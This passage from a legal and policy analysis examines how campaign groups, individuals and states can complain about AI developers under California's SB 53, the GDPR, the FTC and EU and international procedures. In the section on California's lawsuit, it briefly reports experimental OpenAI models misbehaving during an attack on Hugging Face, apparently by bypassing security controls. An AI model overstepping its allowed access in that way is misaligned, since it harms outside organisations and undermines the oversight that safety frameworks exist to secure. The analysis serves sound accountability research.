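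OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It had said in the system card that the extra safeguards were needed only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. It believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. But OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous", and said it had used the system card to clarify what it meant.

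The two sides disagreed about the model as well as the wording. OpenAI said the model had shown no long-range autonomy in proxy evaluations, and that internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this. Proxy evaluations measure something related to autonomy. OpenAI used them because, by its own account, it had no definitive way to measure autonomy itself. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI therefore couldn't rule autonomy out, especially since its previous, less advanced model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

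That last argument is weaker than it seems, because a model can lead a benchmark when its rivals are worse and still fall short of whatever level the framework refers to. OpenAI's inability to prove that the model lacked autonomy is also not a breach, unless the framework required OpenAI to prove this before leaving the safeguards out.

The Midas Project made a stronger argument when it said that OpenAI should have cleared up any ambiguity before releasing the model. SB 53 makes this easy, since OpenAI could have amended its framework, published the new wording with a reason, and released the model under the amended text. Johnston called the potential violation "especially embarrassing" because the law requires so little of companies beyond adopting a plan of their choice, being honest about it and changing it when necessary. If the framework had always meant what OpenAI said it meant, OpenAI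 had nothing to amend. But a company invites suspicion, even if its explanation is true, when it explains an unclear promise on the same day it relies on that explanation.

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said that the relevant documents did not look ambiguous to him. He knows the law well but is not a neutral reader of it, since a second California Legislature analysis lists Encode among the bill's sponsors. OpenAI's reading was not neutral either.

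It is doubtful whether any of this was a formal complaint. Nolan describes a public accusation and does not mention the Midas Project filing anything with the Attorney General or any other authority. A representative of the Attorney General told Nolan that the office was committed to enforcing the state's laws, including new ones on AI transparency and safety, but could not confirm or deny an investigation. That answer does not rule out a private complaint from the group, because the office would have said the same thing either way.

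The Attorney General seems to have announced nothing about GPT-5.3-Codex since then. The office may have looked into the matter and accepted OpenAI's reading, or it may never have looked into it. The first test of SB 53 has therefore produced no public ruling on how to interpret a framework that its own author calls ambiguous, and the next company accused of breaching its framework can make the same argument.

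### The accusation of July 2026 and the state's lawsuit

The attack on Hugging Face led to a more serious accusation. Fortune (2026) reported on 25 July that Calvin and Johnston both thought OpenAI's models had reached "Critical", the highest cyber level in the company's framework. Calvin said the framework requires OpenAI to have certain safeguards in place before it continues developing such a model. He asked whether OpenAI disputed the designation and whether it planned to have those safeguards in place before going further. If the two men were right, OpenAI might have broken its framework by continuing to develop the models, even if it never released them.

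Both were judging from what OpenAI had made public, and even a dramatic attack does not necessarily meet a written definition. The attack also provides little evidence about the earlier accusation, because it involved experimental models tested months later, not GPT-5.3-Codex, although they misbehaved in roughly the way that the disputed safeguards were meant to prevent.

Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation into the attack and subpoenaed OpenAI around the end of September. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that he sued the company on 16 November. The front page of his office's court filing, *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, cites California's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, but not SB 53.

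Some of the allegations would still fit SB 53 quite well. The state claims that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and misled the public about its safeguards. SB 53 could also become relevant to the case indirectly, because the Unfair Competition Law covers business practices that are unlawful under other statutes.

The older laws let the state ask for more than a fine. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the state is seeking court orders, the surrender of profits, and penalties of $2,500 per violation for each defendant. SB 53 allows a much larger penalty per violation, but its enforcement section provides only for penalties, so the state can't use it to force a company to change how it tests models. The Unfair Competition Law also covers misleading statements about safety in general, so the state may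 not have to argue over what OpenAI's framework means.

OpenAI disputes the state's account of its conduct. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said that the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified, and pointed to the technical and independent reports that OpenAI had published since the attack (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). No court has yet ruled on the claims.

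The state didn't need an outside tip to begin the investigation, because OpenAI itself had announced the attack in July, though outsiders may have sent useful tips while it was under way. In the GPT-5.3-Codex case, a watchdog group had to infer the suspected breach from published documents. Two cases are limited evidence, but they suggest that the Attorney General is more likely to act on a large public incident than on a disputed paragraph in a safety framework.

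OpenAI has asked California to widen SB 53. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes the company's proposal to require developers to monitor models in training or evaluation for serious incidents, including conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. The amendment would give complainants a rule that applies before release and does not depend on the wording of a framework. It would help them less if the monitoring results stayed inside the company or went to the state in confidence.

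### New York, Illinois and independent audits

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027, and until then nobody can complain that a developer has broken its main duties under the act. The act resembles SB 53 in most respects that matter to an outsider, since large developers must publish their safety protocols and the state's attorney general brings the cases. MultiState (2025) suggested before the signing that coordination between the two states could help their laws survive a federal challenge.

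New York sets a shorter reporting deadline and higher penalties than California. A developer has 72 hours to report a safety incident after determining that one has occurred, compared with California's usual 15 days, and penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. New York is also creating an office within its Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers. This could give complainants officials whose regular job is to read frameworks and notice when companies depart from them, which California lacks. But the office would still have to persuade the attorney general to go to court over a breach, and an outsider cannot force either of them to act.

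Independent audits would help with a different problem, the lack of evidence. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, an earlier version of SB 53 would have required annual third-party audits of developers' compliance with their own safety protocols. The requirement would have started only in 2030, to give the small AI auditing industry time to grow. The law as passed does not require audits. Developers must describe how they use outside evaluators, but they can choose to use them very little.

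An audit might have changed the argument over GPT-5.3-Codex. An auditor with access to OpenAI's records could have checked whether the misalignment safeguards were in place and asked how staff had interpreted the framework before the release. The Midas Project's case would have looked much weaker if internal documents from 2025 already treated long-range autonomy as a condition, and OpenAI's case would have looked much weaker if that condition first appeared a week before launch.

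Whether outsiders could use an audit depends on what the auditor publishes. A one-line statement that the company complied "in all material respects" would mostly help the company, which could cite it to critics. A report that listed each promise, the evidence checked and any exceptions would give a campaign group specific facts to put in a complaint. Any audits under other state measures, such as Illinois's SB 315, would also be of little use to complainants if only the company and the state could read the reports. Auditors whom the developer chooses and pays also have a reason to be lenient, as in financial auditing.

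### Enforcement by the attorney general alone

Companies have good reasons to prefer a single enforcer. If anyone could sue over a framework, courts in different counties might interpret the same sentence differently, and a developer could face a lawsuit after every release. Some suits would come from competitors, or from lawyers hoping the company would pay to avoid handing over internal documents. Private suits could also make the frameworks vaguer, because a company's lawyers would cut every specific promise that an outsider could sue over. The public would then have fewer grounds for complaint.

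An attorney general can also investigate in ways that a private group would struggle to. Bonta's office could demand answers from OpenAI before suing. In 2025 it announced plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025). Even so, the state says OpenAI answered its subpoenas mainly with public information and redacted messages. A campaign group with a few staff would probably have got less.

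The risk is that the attorney general does nothing and nobody else can act. Attorneys general have limited staff and many laws to enforce. They are also elected, and the AI industry is important to California's finances. The Los Angeles Times cites a report that the state attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and that this funding had helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus. Bonta sued anyway, so he is evidently willing to confront a company of that size. His successor may not be, and SB 53 would give the public no way to object to a failure to enforce the law.

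It is also hard to criticise the office for inaction when it won't say whether it is investigating. The office has fair reasons for this secrecy, since announcing an investigation can damage a company that has done nothing wrong or warn a guilty one. But the secrecy has no time limit, as the long silence over GPT-5.3-Codex shows.

California's Proposition 65, a 1986 law on warnings about toxic chemicals, offers a compromise. Private parties can sue in the public interest, but they must first give the company and the Attorney General 60 days' notice. If a public prosecutor takes up the case, the private party can't bring its own. Businesses have long complained that the law supports lawyers who send notices mainly to collect settlements, which is a risk of private enforcement.

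For frontier AI, the legislature could copy the notice procedure but leave out the financial reward. A group would send its evidence to the Attorney General, and if the office did not act within a set period, the group could ask a court to declare what the developer's framework required and whether the developer had complied. The group could not win penalties or damages, though the loser might have to pay legal fees, which would restore some of the incentive to sue for profit. The most serious drawback is that companies would still have a reason to write vaguer promises. The legislature could reduce this problem by requiring frameworks to state certain things precisely, such as which safeguards apply at which risk level. That requirement alone might have prevented the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex.

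## Complaints about AI under data protection and consumer law

Outsiders were complaining about AI developers under data protection and consumer law in 2023, before the EU adopted its AI Act or California passed SB 53. The results so far are modest. In the EU, no individual's complaint seems to have led to a published decision against OpenAI, although the best-documented cases concern its chatbot, ChatGPT. European regulators have fined the company once, in a case that began without a complaint, and a court has since annulled the fine.

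### What a complainant can demand under the GDPR

Since May 2018, Article 77 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has let people complain to a national data protection authority if they think someone is processing their personal data unlawfully. The authority must handle the complaint, investigate it "to the extent appropriate", and tell the complainant about progress and the outcome within a reasonable period. It must make filing easy and normally can't charge for it. These rules give complainants a good deal more than Article 85 of the AI Act does.

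Article 78 of the GDPR lets complainants challenge an authority's binding decision in court, such as the rejection of a complaint. They can also sue if the authority doesn't handle the complaint or doesn't update them within three months. The right to sue over silence is weaker than it looks, because an authority can probably avoid a suit by sending a short letter saying that the investigation continues.

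Under Article 80, a complainant can ask a non-profit to do all this on their behalf if the group has public-interest aims and works on data protection. The best-known such group is noyb, a Vienna organisation that Maximillian Schrems co-founded after his complaint about Facebook. Member states may let such groups complain without anyone's mandate, but they don't have to, so a campaign group usually needs to find a person whose data the developer has processed. That is easy when a chatbot invents a crime and attributes it to a named man, but nearly impossible when the complaint is that a developer skipped a test for cyberattacks.

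### How far a regulator must investigate

The EU Court of Justice has ruled over several years on how far these rights extend, mostly siding with complainants on investigations and with regulators on penalties.

Its rulings of 7 December 2023 concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency. Two people whose debts had been discharged in insolvency complained that SCHUFA kept a record of this for three years, although the public register deleted it after six months. The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse rejected their complaints and argued that a court could do little more than check that he had dealt with them, much as if they were petitions. The Court held that courts must review such decisions in full, on the facts as well as the law. In a separate SCHUFA case decided the same day, a woman who had been refused a loan went to court after the commissioner rejected her complaint.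 The Court held that calculating a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if lenders rely heavily on it, a ruling that affects automated scoring across the EU.

*Judgment of the Court of Justice in Case C-768/21 Land Hessen* (2024), circulated by the Council of the European Union, set a limit. An employee of a savings bank had looked at a customer's data several times without permission. The bank told the Hesse commissioner but not the customer, who found out by chance and complained in July 2020. The commissioner questioned the bank, accepted that the risk to the customer was low, and took no action against the bank, but the customer wanted it fined.

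The Court held that a complainant has no right to have a company fined. A regulator that finds a breach must respond appropriately and use its corrective powers if they are needed to put things right. In exceptional cases it may decide not to use them, for instance when the company has already ended the breach and made sure that it won't recur. This is broadly sensible, but it makes the regulator's fact-finding more important. The bank's reassurance was based partly on the employee's written statement that she had neither copied the data nor passed them on, and a regulator that closes a case on that basis needs good reason to believe the statement.

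In *Österreichische Datenschutzbehörde v F R* (2025), the Court limited when a data protection authority can reject complaints as "excessive". A man identified as F R had sent the Austrian authority 77 similar complaints against different companies in about 20 months, and the authority refused to act on another one on that ground. According to noyb's *Austrian data protection authority slammed by CJEU* (2025), the authority had set a ceiling of two complaints a month per person. The Court held that the number of complaints alone does not make them excessive and that the authority must show an abusive intention, such as trying to paralyse it with requests. If an authority lacks the staff to handle its complaints, the member state has to provide more. Where there is abuse, the authority can charge a fee or refuse to act, and must give reasons for its choice.

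F R had filed the disputed complaint in February 2020 because a company had not answered his request for his data within a month. The ruling came nearly five years later, in January 2025. It established the conditions under which the authority could refuse to look at a complaint about a missing reply, and the case then went back to the Austrian courts. Other people had also been waiting, since Schoenherr's *Austria* (2025) counts six decisions on such requests by Austria's Supreme Administrative Court later in January 2025.

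### noyb's complaints about false statements by ChatGPT

noyb filed its first complaint about ChatGPT with the Austrian authority on 29 April 2024. The chatbot had given a wrong date of birth for the complainant, a public figure. OpenAI answered that it could not correct such data and could only block certain prompts, according to heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer*. The GDPR requires personal data to be accurate, and the two sides agree on most of what happened. What remains is largely a question of law: whether the accuracy rule applies in the ordinary way to text that a model generates by predicting likely words. No decision on the complaint seems to be public more than two and a half years later.

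The second complaint was more serious. The BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children* reports that when Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian, asked ChatGPT about himself, it told him that he had killed two of his sons and been jailed for 21 years. On 20 March 2025, noyb (2025) complained to Norway's data protection authority on his behalf under Article 80. It asked the authority to fine OpenAI and to make it delete the defamatory output and adjust the model so that it stopped producing inaccurate results.

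The Norwegian authority confirmed receipt on the same day and sent updates in April and May. By 30 June, the Irish Data Protection Commission was in charge, according to noyb's case log. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", the authority in the country of a company's main European establishment leads cases about cross-border data processing, and OpenAI's main establishment is in Dublin. Holmen could file at home in his own language, but an authority in another country now has the most control over how quickly his case moves. The case was still pending 20 months after filing, according to noyb.

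Meanwhile, ChatGPT has stopped producing the story. noyb attributes this to the chatbot's internet search, which finds current information about Holmen. OpenAI might now argue, citing *Land Hessen*, that the breach has ended and there is nothing left to correct. But the Court also required the company's processing to comply with the law from then on, and search may only hide whatever in the model produced the story. A screenshot is enough to prove what answer Holmen once got from ChatGPT, but the Irish authority would have to test the model or get an answer from OpenAI to find out whether it could still produce the accusation with search switched off.

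### Italy's own case against OpenAI

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, explains in its *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024) that it opened its case on its own initiative after press reports of a bug in ChatGPT. The bug had let some users see the titles of other people's conversations on 20 March 2023. OpenAI later confirmed that it could also have exposed names, email addresses and some payment details of paying subscribers.

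On 30 March the Garante ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy, and on 11 April it offered to lift the ban if the company met nine conditions. By 28 April OpenAI reported that it had met seven of them. It had published an explanation of how it used personal data for training, created a form for objecting to that use, and introduced an age check at registration. The Garante obtained these changes in less than six weeks, and no complaint against OpenAI in Europe has publicly achieved as much since.

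The rest of the case took much longer. After two rounds of questions, the Garante formally accused OpenAI in January 2024. In November it decided to fine the company €15 million, and it announced the fine on 20 December. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body* (2024) called it the first fine for generative AI under the GDPR.

One accusation shows how the regulator established facts about a company whose internal discussions it couldn't observe. The GDPR requires a legal basis for processing personal data, such as consent or a "legitimate interest", and the Garante wanted to know whether OpenAI had identified one for training before it released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. OpenAI supplied an impact assessment whose first draft was dated 24 February 2023 and an undated assessment of its legitimate interests. The GDPR requires a company to be able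 to demonstrate its compliance, so the Garante did not have to prove that nobody at OpenAI had considered the question earlier.

OpenAI largely accepted the dates. It said that it had begun work on the documents on 11 January 2023, and argued that the GDPR had not applied until people in the EU began using the service, which it had launched as a research preview. OpenAI and the Garante also agreed that the company had told the Irish authority about the bug within 72 hours and had not told the Garante, but they disagreed about whether that was enough. The investigation had settled the main facts on both points, so the courts mainly had to decide questions of law.

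The court in Rome did not decide those questions. In its judgment of 18 March 2026, the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the whole decision because the Garante had lost competence before making it. The Irish authority had recognised OpenAI's Dublin subsidiary as its European establishment on 15 February 2024, three weeks after the formal accusation. Under an opinion of the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, a pending case moves to the new lead authority unless a final decision already exists. The Garante replied that this applied only to continuing infringements, and that the ones it had punished had ended before the Irish authority took charge. But the opinion describes the issue as arising "mainly" with continuing infringements, and the court took that word to mean that it could also arise with completed ones. The court added that competence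 could not sensibly depend on the nature of the infringement, since a court would then have to examine the merits before it could determine which authority was competent.

The annulment therefore doesn't clear OpenAI of anything. The Cross-Border Data Forum (2026) published a comment whose author had doubted whether the fine was proportionate but thought the underlying findings hard to contest. *Establish, Then Escape?*, an article on the European Law Blog, finds the court's reasoning on competence unpersuasive and warns of an enforcement gap during the launch period of AI products. The gap is real because a company can launch a product, set up a European subsidiary while a regulator is investigating, and so move the case to another country. Ireland could still take up the old accusations, but only more than three years after the events. When the Forum's comment appeared, the Garante could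 still appeal, and no appeal seems to have been reported since.

The AI Act avoids this problem for general-purpose models because the Commission alone supervises them, so a developer cannot change its regulator by moving from Milan to Dublin. But no other regulator can step in if the Commission does nothing.

In Canada, a complaint did lead to a finding. The federal privacy commissioner opened an investigation of ChatGPT in April 2023 in response to a complaint that OpenAI was using personal information without consent, and provincial regulators joined the following month. PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close* (2026) reports that Canadian regulators found in May 2026 that ChatGPT had collected personal data without valid consent from the outset. The investigation took three years, about as long as the Italian case took from the bug to the annulment,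 but it ended with a finding on the substance of the complaint.

### Requests to the US Federal Trade Commission

In the United States, the closest federal equivalent is a complaint to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. Anyone can ask the FTC to investigate a company but can't force it to, because American courts have presumed since a 1985 Supreme Court ruling that they can't review an agency's decision not to enforce the law. An American complainant who hears nothing therefore has no right equivalent to the one in Article 78.

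The Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research and advocacy group in Washington, complained to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) about OpenAI on 30 March 2023, the same day as the Italian ban. It argued that GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, was biased, deceptive and a risk to privacy and public safety, and it drew much of its evidence from OpenAI's own system card. It asked the FTC to halt further commercial releases of GPT-4 and require independent assessments.

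In July 2023 the *Washington Post* published a 20-page demand for information that the FTC had sent to OpenAI. The demand covered many subjects, including false statements about real people and the March 2023 bug. The complaint may have prompted the demand, but the FTC never confirmed this, and press coverage that spring had given the agency plenty of other reasons to investigate. The FTC seems to have announced neither charges nor the end of the investigation. The investigation didn't stop OpenAI from selling GPT-4 and then replacing it with more capable models.

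In June 2025 the Consumer Federation of America and a coalition of other groups filed a narrower complaint, asking the FTC and state authorities to investigate Character.AI and Meta over chatbots that posed as therapists and claimed to hold professional licences. The target was well chosen, because anyone could check the central fact by asking a chatbot whether it had a licence, and falsely claiming to be a licensed professional is a familiar kind of deception. In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including Meta, OpenAI and Character.AI's developer, to explain how they test and monitor companion chatbots for harm to children. Again it didn't credit the complaint. It used a power meant for studies rather than for cases against particular companies, so the order fell short of what the groups had wanted.

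Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 rather than complaining to an agency, as the Center for AI and Digital Policy had done. The Center had to persuade the agency that its concerns deserved attention, and its part was largely over once it had filed. As the plaintiff, Florida could start its case without an agency's agreement, and it chose its own claims and the orders it wanted. OpenAI has to answer in court, and a judge has to deal with the case unless the parties settle or the state withdraws it. If the case goes far enough, Florida can also demand internal documents and question employees under oath.

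However, a lawsuit doesn't make the state's allegations any truer than a campaign group's. A judge may dismiss the case on a point of law before anyone has examined the facts, or the parties may settle without OpenAI admitting anything. For an outsider, a well-documented complaint to a state attorney general can probably be more useful than one to the FTC, since there are 50 state attorneys general and one may be interested. They can act under general consumer law on misleading claims about any AI product, whereas the attorney general's role under SB 53 covers only California and the largest risks.

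### Figures on complaints and investigations

Complaints make up much of the work of European data protection authorities. In its July 2024 report on the GDPR, the European Commission wrote that these authorities received more than 100,000 complaints a year and had opened a little over 20,000 investigations on their own initiative since 2018. These figures aren't enough to calculate the share of investigations that began with a complaint, because authorities settle or reject many complaints without much of an investigation, and they may open a case "on their own initiative" after several people have complained about the same company. Outsiders can't calculate even a rough share for the FTC, which keeps most investigations confidential.

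Few GDPR cases end in a fine. Between 2018 and 2023, 1.3 percent did, according to European Data Protection Board data cited by PPC Land. Portugal's authority opened 3,201 cases in 2025 and imposed two fines, totalling €47,000. Ireland's fines are far larger, at about €2.8 billion by mid-2024, but noyb claims that the authority had collected only 0.6 percent of what it imposed on big companies. noyb often opposes the Irish authority. Companies were also still contesting billions of euros in court, so the low figure reflects appeals more than refusals to pay. A low rate of fines is also weaker evidence of failure than it seems, since a complainant may have wanted only an order or a quick correction.

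Some complaints take weeks to resolve and others take years. The Commission's report gave national medians of between one and twelve months from receipt to closure. The Hesse commissioner answered the savings bank's customer in less than six weeks. PPC Land describes a much longer case, a complaint about Meta's use of sensitive data filed on 25 May 2018, the day the GDPR began to apply. In January 2025 an EU court was still ruling on whether the Irish authority had to investigate it further. Complaints about AI developers look more like the Meta case than the median complaint, because they involve large companies, several countries and unsettled law.

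These figures cannot show how complaints about safety duties would fare. Most GDPR complainants have the advantage of complaining about their own data. They know their own date of birth or criminal record, they can ask the company for the data it holds on them, and they can tell whether it replied. But someone who suspects that a developer tested the wrong version of a frontier model has no right to ask for the test log. The statistics also count only the breaches that somebody noticed and reported, so a year without complaints about skipped safety tests could mean either that developers skipped none or that nobody outside the companies could tell that they had.

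The Italian case suggests how a complainant might narrow that gap. The Garante got furthest where OpenAI had to be able to produce a document that turned out to be late or undated. If a complainant alleges that a developer can't show when it carried out a required assessment, the regulator has something definite to demand. To decide whether the assessment was inadequate, the regulator would have to judge the quality of technical work that the complainant has never seen.

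## International complaints against states and multinational companies

In November 2026, six EU countries still had no authority of the kind the AI Act requires, so people there had nowhere to send most complaints about AI companies under Article 85. They could complain about their government instead, but only to a body above the state that accepts such complaints. For AI rules, that is mainly the European Commission, which can choose whether to act.

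### Complaints to the Commission about a member state

Anyone can complain to the European Commission that a member state is breaking EU law. The complainant fills in a standard form, pays nothing and doesn't have to be personally affected. The Commission aims to decide within a year whether to open an infringement procedure. If it plans to close the file, it normally gives the complainant four weeks to object. But the EU Court of Justice held in 1989 that the Commission is free to decide whether to pursue a state, so a complainant can't sue the Commission for refusing.

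If the Commission goes ahead, it sends the government a letter of formal notice, usually with two months to reply. It can then issue a "reasoned opinion", which The Brussels Times' *EU crackdown intensifies as member states face legal action* describes as a formal request to comply with EU law, and then take the state to the Court of Justice. If the state ignores the Court's ruling, it may face a further case under Article 260 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, as EU Reporter's *Commission adopts monthly infringements package* explains, and the Court can then impose a fine. The complainant is not a party to these proceedings and receives none of the fine.

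A complaint that a state has named no authority needs hardly any evidence. The deadline was 2 August 2025, and the Commission publishes a list of the national contact points. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) counted eight of the 27 member states on that list in March 2026. According to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Ευρώπη* (2026), a Greek newspaper article that draws on reporting by Politico, 16 countries had still not complied in November. Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Hungary and Slovakia had named no authority, and the other ten had made a provisional choice that still needed formal approval.

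Those ten would be slightly harder to accuse, because a complainant would have to argue a point of law, that a provisional choice of authority doesn't meet the deadline, rather than just show that the government hasn't announced one. The European Commission put some countries with provisional choices on its list anyway, and in spring 2026 it marked Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain as still awaiting final adoption.

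The Commission has said only that it "may" open a procedure against a state that names no authority. EDRi's *The European Commission and Member States must keep AI Act national implementation* (2025), an open letter from 31 civil society groups, demanded urgent action in September 2025. More than a year later, Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member of the European Parliament, asked the Commission to start formal proceedings, which suggests it had not done so. Unlike an open letter, a formal complaint would at least have given these critics a date by which to expect a decision.

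The Commission acted faster on the Digital Services Act than on the AI Act. The Digital Services Act required states to name a coordinator by 17 February 2024. *Infringement proceedings against six EU member states* (Golunova, 2024) records letters of formal notice to six countries in July 2024. By 7 May 2025, less than 15 months after the deadline, the Commission had decided to take five countries to court, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission takes five Member States to CJEU*. Politico reported on Lagodinsky's letter 15 months after the AI Act's deadline.

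It has also been much slower. EUbusiness' *November 2026 EU infringements package* (2026) reports that on 19 November the Commission sent letters to Bulgaria, Greece, Malta and Poland over the EU's Deforestation Regulation, which required states to name authorities by the end of 2023. Bulgaria had done so for every commodity except rubber. The EU had repeatedly postponed that regulation's duties on companies, which may explain why the Commission waited. The EU has also postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties, but the Act's prohibitions already apply, so people in a state that hasn't named an authority are without a regulator now.

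It would be harder to show that an authority exists but can't do its job. The AI Act requires governments to give their authorities adequate money, staff and expertise. The Commission could quite easily find out how many people an authority employs, but it would then have to decide whether that is enough, which is a mixed question.

A state can also break the Act through its own use of AI. The 31 groups singled out Hungary for a law that allows facial recognition to monitor Pride events. According to Biometric Update's *Digital rights groups urge EU to implement AI Act according to schedule*, legal experts say the Act prohibits this. With narrow exceptions, the Act bans police from using "real-time" facial recognition in public places. Investigators could establish how long Hungarian police take to match a face against a database. If they found that it takes an hour, lawyers could still dispute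 whether that counts as real time, because the Act's definition includes "limited short delays".

### Complaints to the European Ombudsman about the Commission

A complainant whose case has stalled at the Commission can turn to the European Ombudsman (Teresa Anjinho since 2025). EU citizens, residents and organisations can complain to her, normally after raising the problem with the institution itself. She can examine whether the Commission handled an infringement complaint properly, but she doesn't investigate the member state. In May 2026, amministrativo.it (2026), an Italian site that collects official notices, listed one of her decisions, with a file number from 2018, on a complaint against Finland about psychotherapists' qualifications.

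One complaint about AI concerns the Code of Practice for general-purpose models. A member of the European Parliament pointed out that the AI Act requires providers to keep information on the energy their models consume, including during development, while the code seems to exempt them in some circumstances. The Commission replied that it could only judge whether the code as a whole was adequate. The European Ombudswoman, Anjinho, opened an inquiry on 19 February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies between guidelines on AI Act* (2026). The European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation* reports that she asked the Commission to address the discrepancy and to explain why it thought it couldn't assess individual parts of the code. There is little to investigate,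 since anyone can compare the two texts, and the complainant mainly needed someone the Commission would feel obliged to answer.

A complaint to the European Ombudsman sometimes secures only a reply. In June 2025, someone complained that the European Commission had not replied in time to a request for the Spanish version of its guidelines on prohibited AI practices. The Commission then replied, and the Ombudsman closed the case that October without examining the substance, according to her *Decision on the European Commission’s failure to take a final decision* (2025). MLex's *Unanswered query over EU industrial AI envoy's impartiality draws in ombudsman* (2026) reports that campaign groups wrote to the Commission in June 2026 about the impartiality of its envoy for industrial AI, the chairman of Siemens, and also received no reply before the Ombudsman took up the matter. She asked the Commission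 to correct its failure to reply.

A finding about the social network X may be more useful to people seeking evidence about AI models. The Commission had refused to release X's report on the risks of its service, arguing that publication could undermine an investigation and harm the company's commercial interests. In May 2026 the Ombudsman called this maladministration, because the Commission had relied on general arguments without assessing the report individually (MLex's *Refusal of access to X risk report under EU digital law* (2026) summarises the decision). A group that asks the AI Office for a model provider's safety report could cite the same reasoning. However, the finding isn't binding, and an individual assessment could still end in a refusal.

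The institutions usually cooperate. According to the European Ombudsman, they followed 89 percent of the solutions that Anjinho proposed during inquiries in 2025. That figure covers only complaints that got far enough for her to propose a solution. The Good Lobby's *Record high complaints to the European Ombudsman* (2026) reports nearly 3,500 complaints and 492 inquiries that year.

### The Council of Europe's AI convention

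The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, has written the first binding international treaty on AI. Each party must report to a Conference of the Parties within two years of joining and periodically after that, but the treaty does not provide for individuals to complain to an international body. If two states disagree about the treaty, they negotiate, and the Conference can help them reach a "friendly settlement". ICT4Peace's *The first international treaty on AI governance* (2024) describes the institutional support as "relatively light", with no dedicated implementing organisation.

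The convention requires each state to let the people concerned complain to a national authority. If a state ignores this duty, the person can't take the matter to the Conference. She might be able to bring a lawsuit in the European Court of Human Rights, which applies a different treaty, but she would normally have to be a victim herself and to have tried the national courts first. In 2023 the court ruled against Russia over its use of facial recognition to find a man who had protested alone in the Moscow metro.

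Even the reports have yet to start, because the convention needs five ratifications to take effect, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. The EU ratified it on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026), and Albania became the 21st signatory a month later. The EU's was still the only ratification in September, according to Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), a Hungarian article on the work of the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh. Jimoh calls the convention "expressive hard law", meaning that it is binding in form but so far mostly signals support. Governments get credit for signing, but ratifying would bring scrutiny by other states closer.

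The treaty also excludes national defence, as well as research and development unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. It might therefore not cover a frontier model that a developer uses only in its own laboratory.

### The Aarhus Convention's compliance committee

Environmental law has a procedure much closer to what AI campaigners might want. The Aarhus Convention of 1998, whose parties include the EU and most European countries, gives the public rights to obtain environmental information, take part in decisions and go to court. Since 2003 its Compliance Committee has accepted "communications" from any member of the public alleging that a party is breaking the convention. Complainants needn't be victims or live in the country they complain about, though the committee considers whether they could have used a remedy there.

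The committee's independent experts decide whether to admit a communication, without a vote by governments. The state has up to five months to answer. The committee may then hold a hearing. It sends draft findings to both sides before issuing final findings on whether the state has complied, so it interprets the law as well as establishing facts. Governments then decide, at a meeting of all the parties, whether to endorse the findings. They can also caution a state or suspend some of its rights under the convention.

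ClientEarth, an environmental law group, used the procedure against the EU in 2008. It argued that the EU's rules made it almost impossible for campaign groups to challenge EU decisions in court. The committee, which can't fine anyone, completed its findings in 2017 and largely agreed. The EU then declined to let the other parties endorse them, which no party had done before, and the parties postponed the matter for four years. In October 2021, nearly 13 years after the complaint, the EU responded to the findings by widening the right of campaign groups to have its decisions reviewed. The parties endorsed the findings later that month.

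The procedure had less effect on Belarus, which had dissolved an environmental group called Ecohome. The parties voted in 2021 to suspend the country's rights under the convention, and Belarus left it the following year.

### Representations and complaints at the International Labour Organization

The International Labour Organization (ILO), a UN agency in which governments, employers and unions all vote, has two procedures. Under one, a union or employers' association can file a "representation" that a state is not observing an ILO convention it has ratified. The ILO's Governing Body decides whether to accept the representation, and usually appoints a committee of three people, one each from governments, employers and unions, to reach conclusions. Individuals cannot file, so a warehouse worker whose government tolerated unlawful management by algorithm would need a union to take up the case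 and a convention that covered it.

The ILO reserves the word "complaint" for a rarer procedure. A complaint can come from another state that has ratified the same convention or from a delegate to the ILO's annual conference, so unions can use the procedure through worker delegates. The Governing Body may then set up a commission of inquiry, whose report must include findings on "all questions of fact" relevant to the dispute as well as recommendations. A government that rejects the recommendations can take the case to the International Court of Justice.

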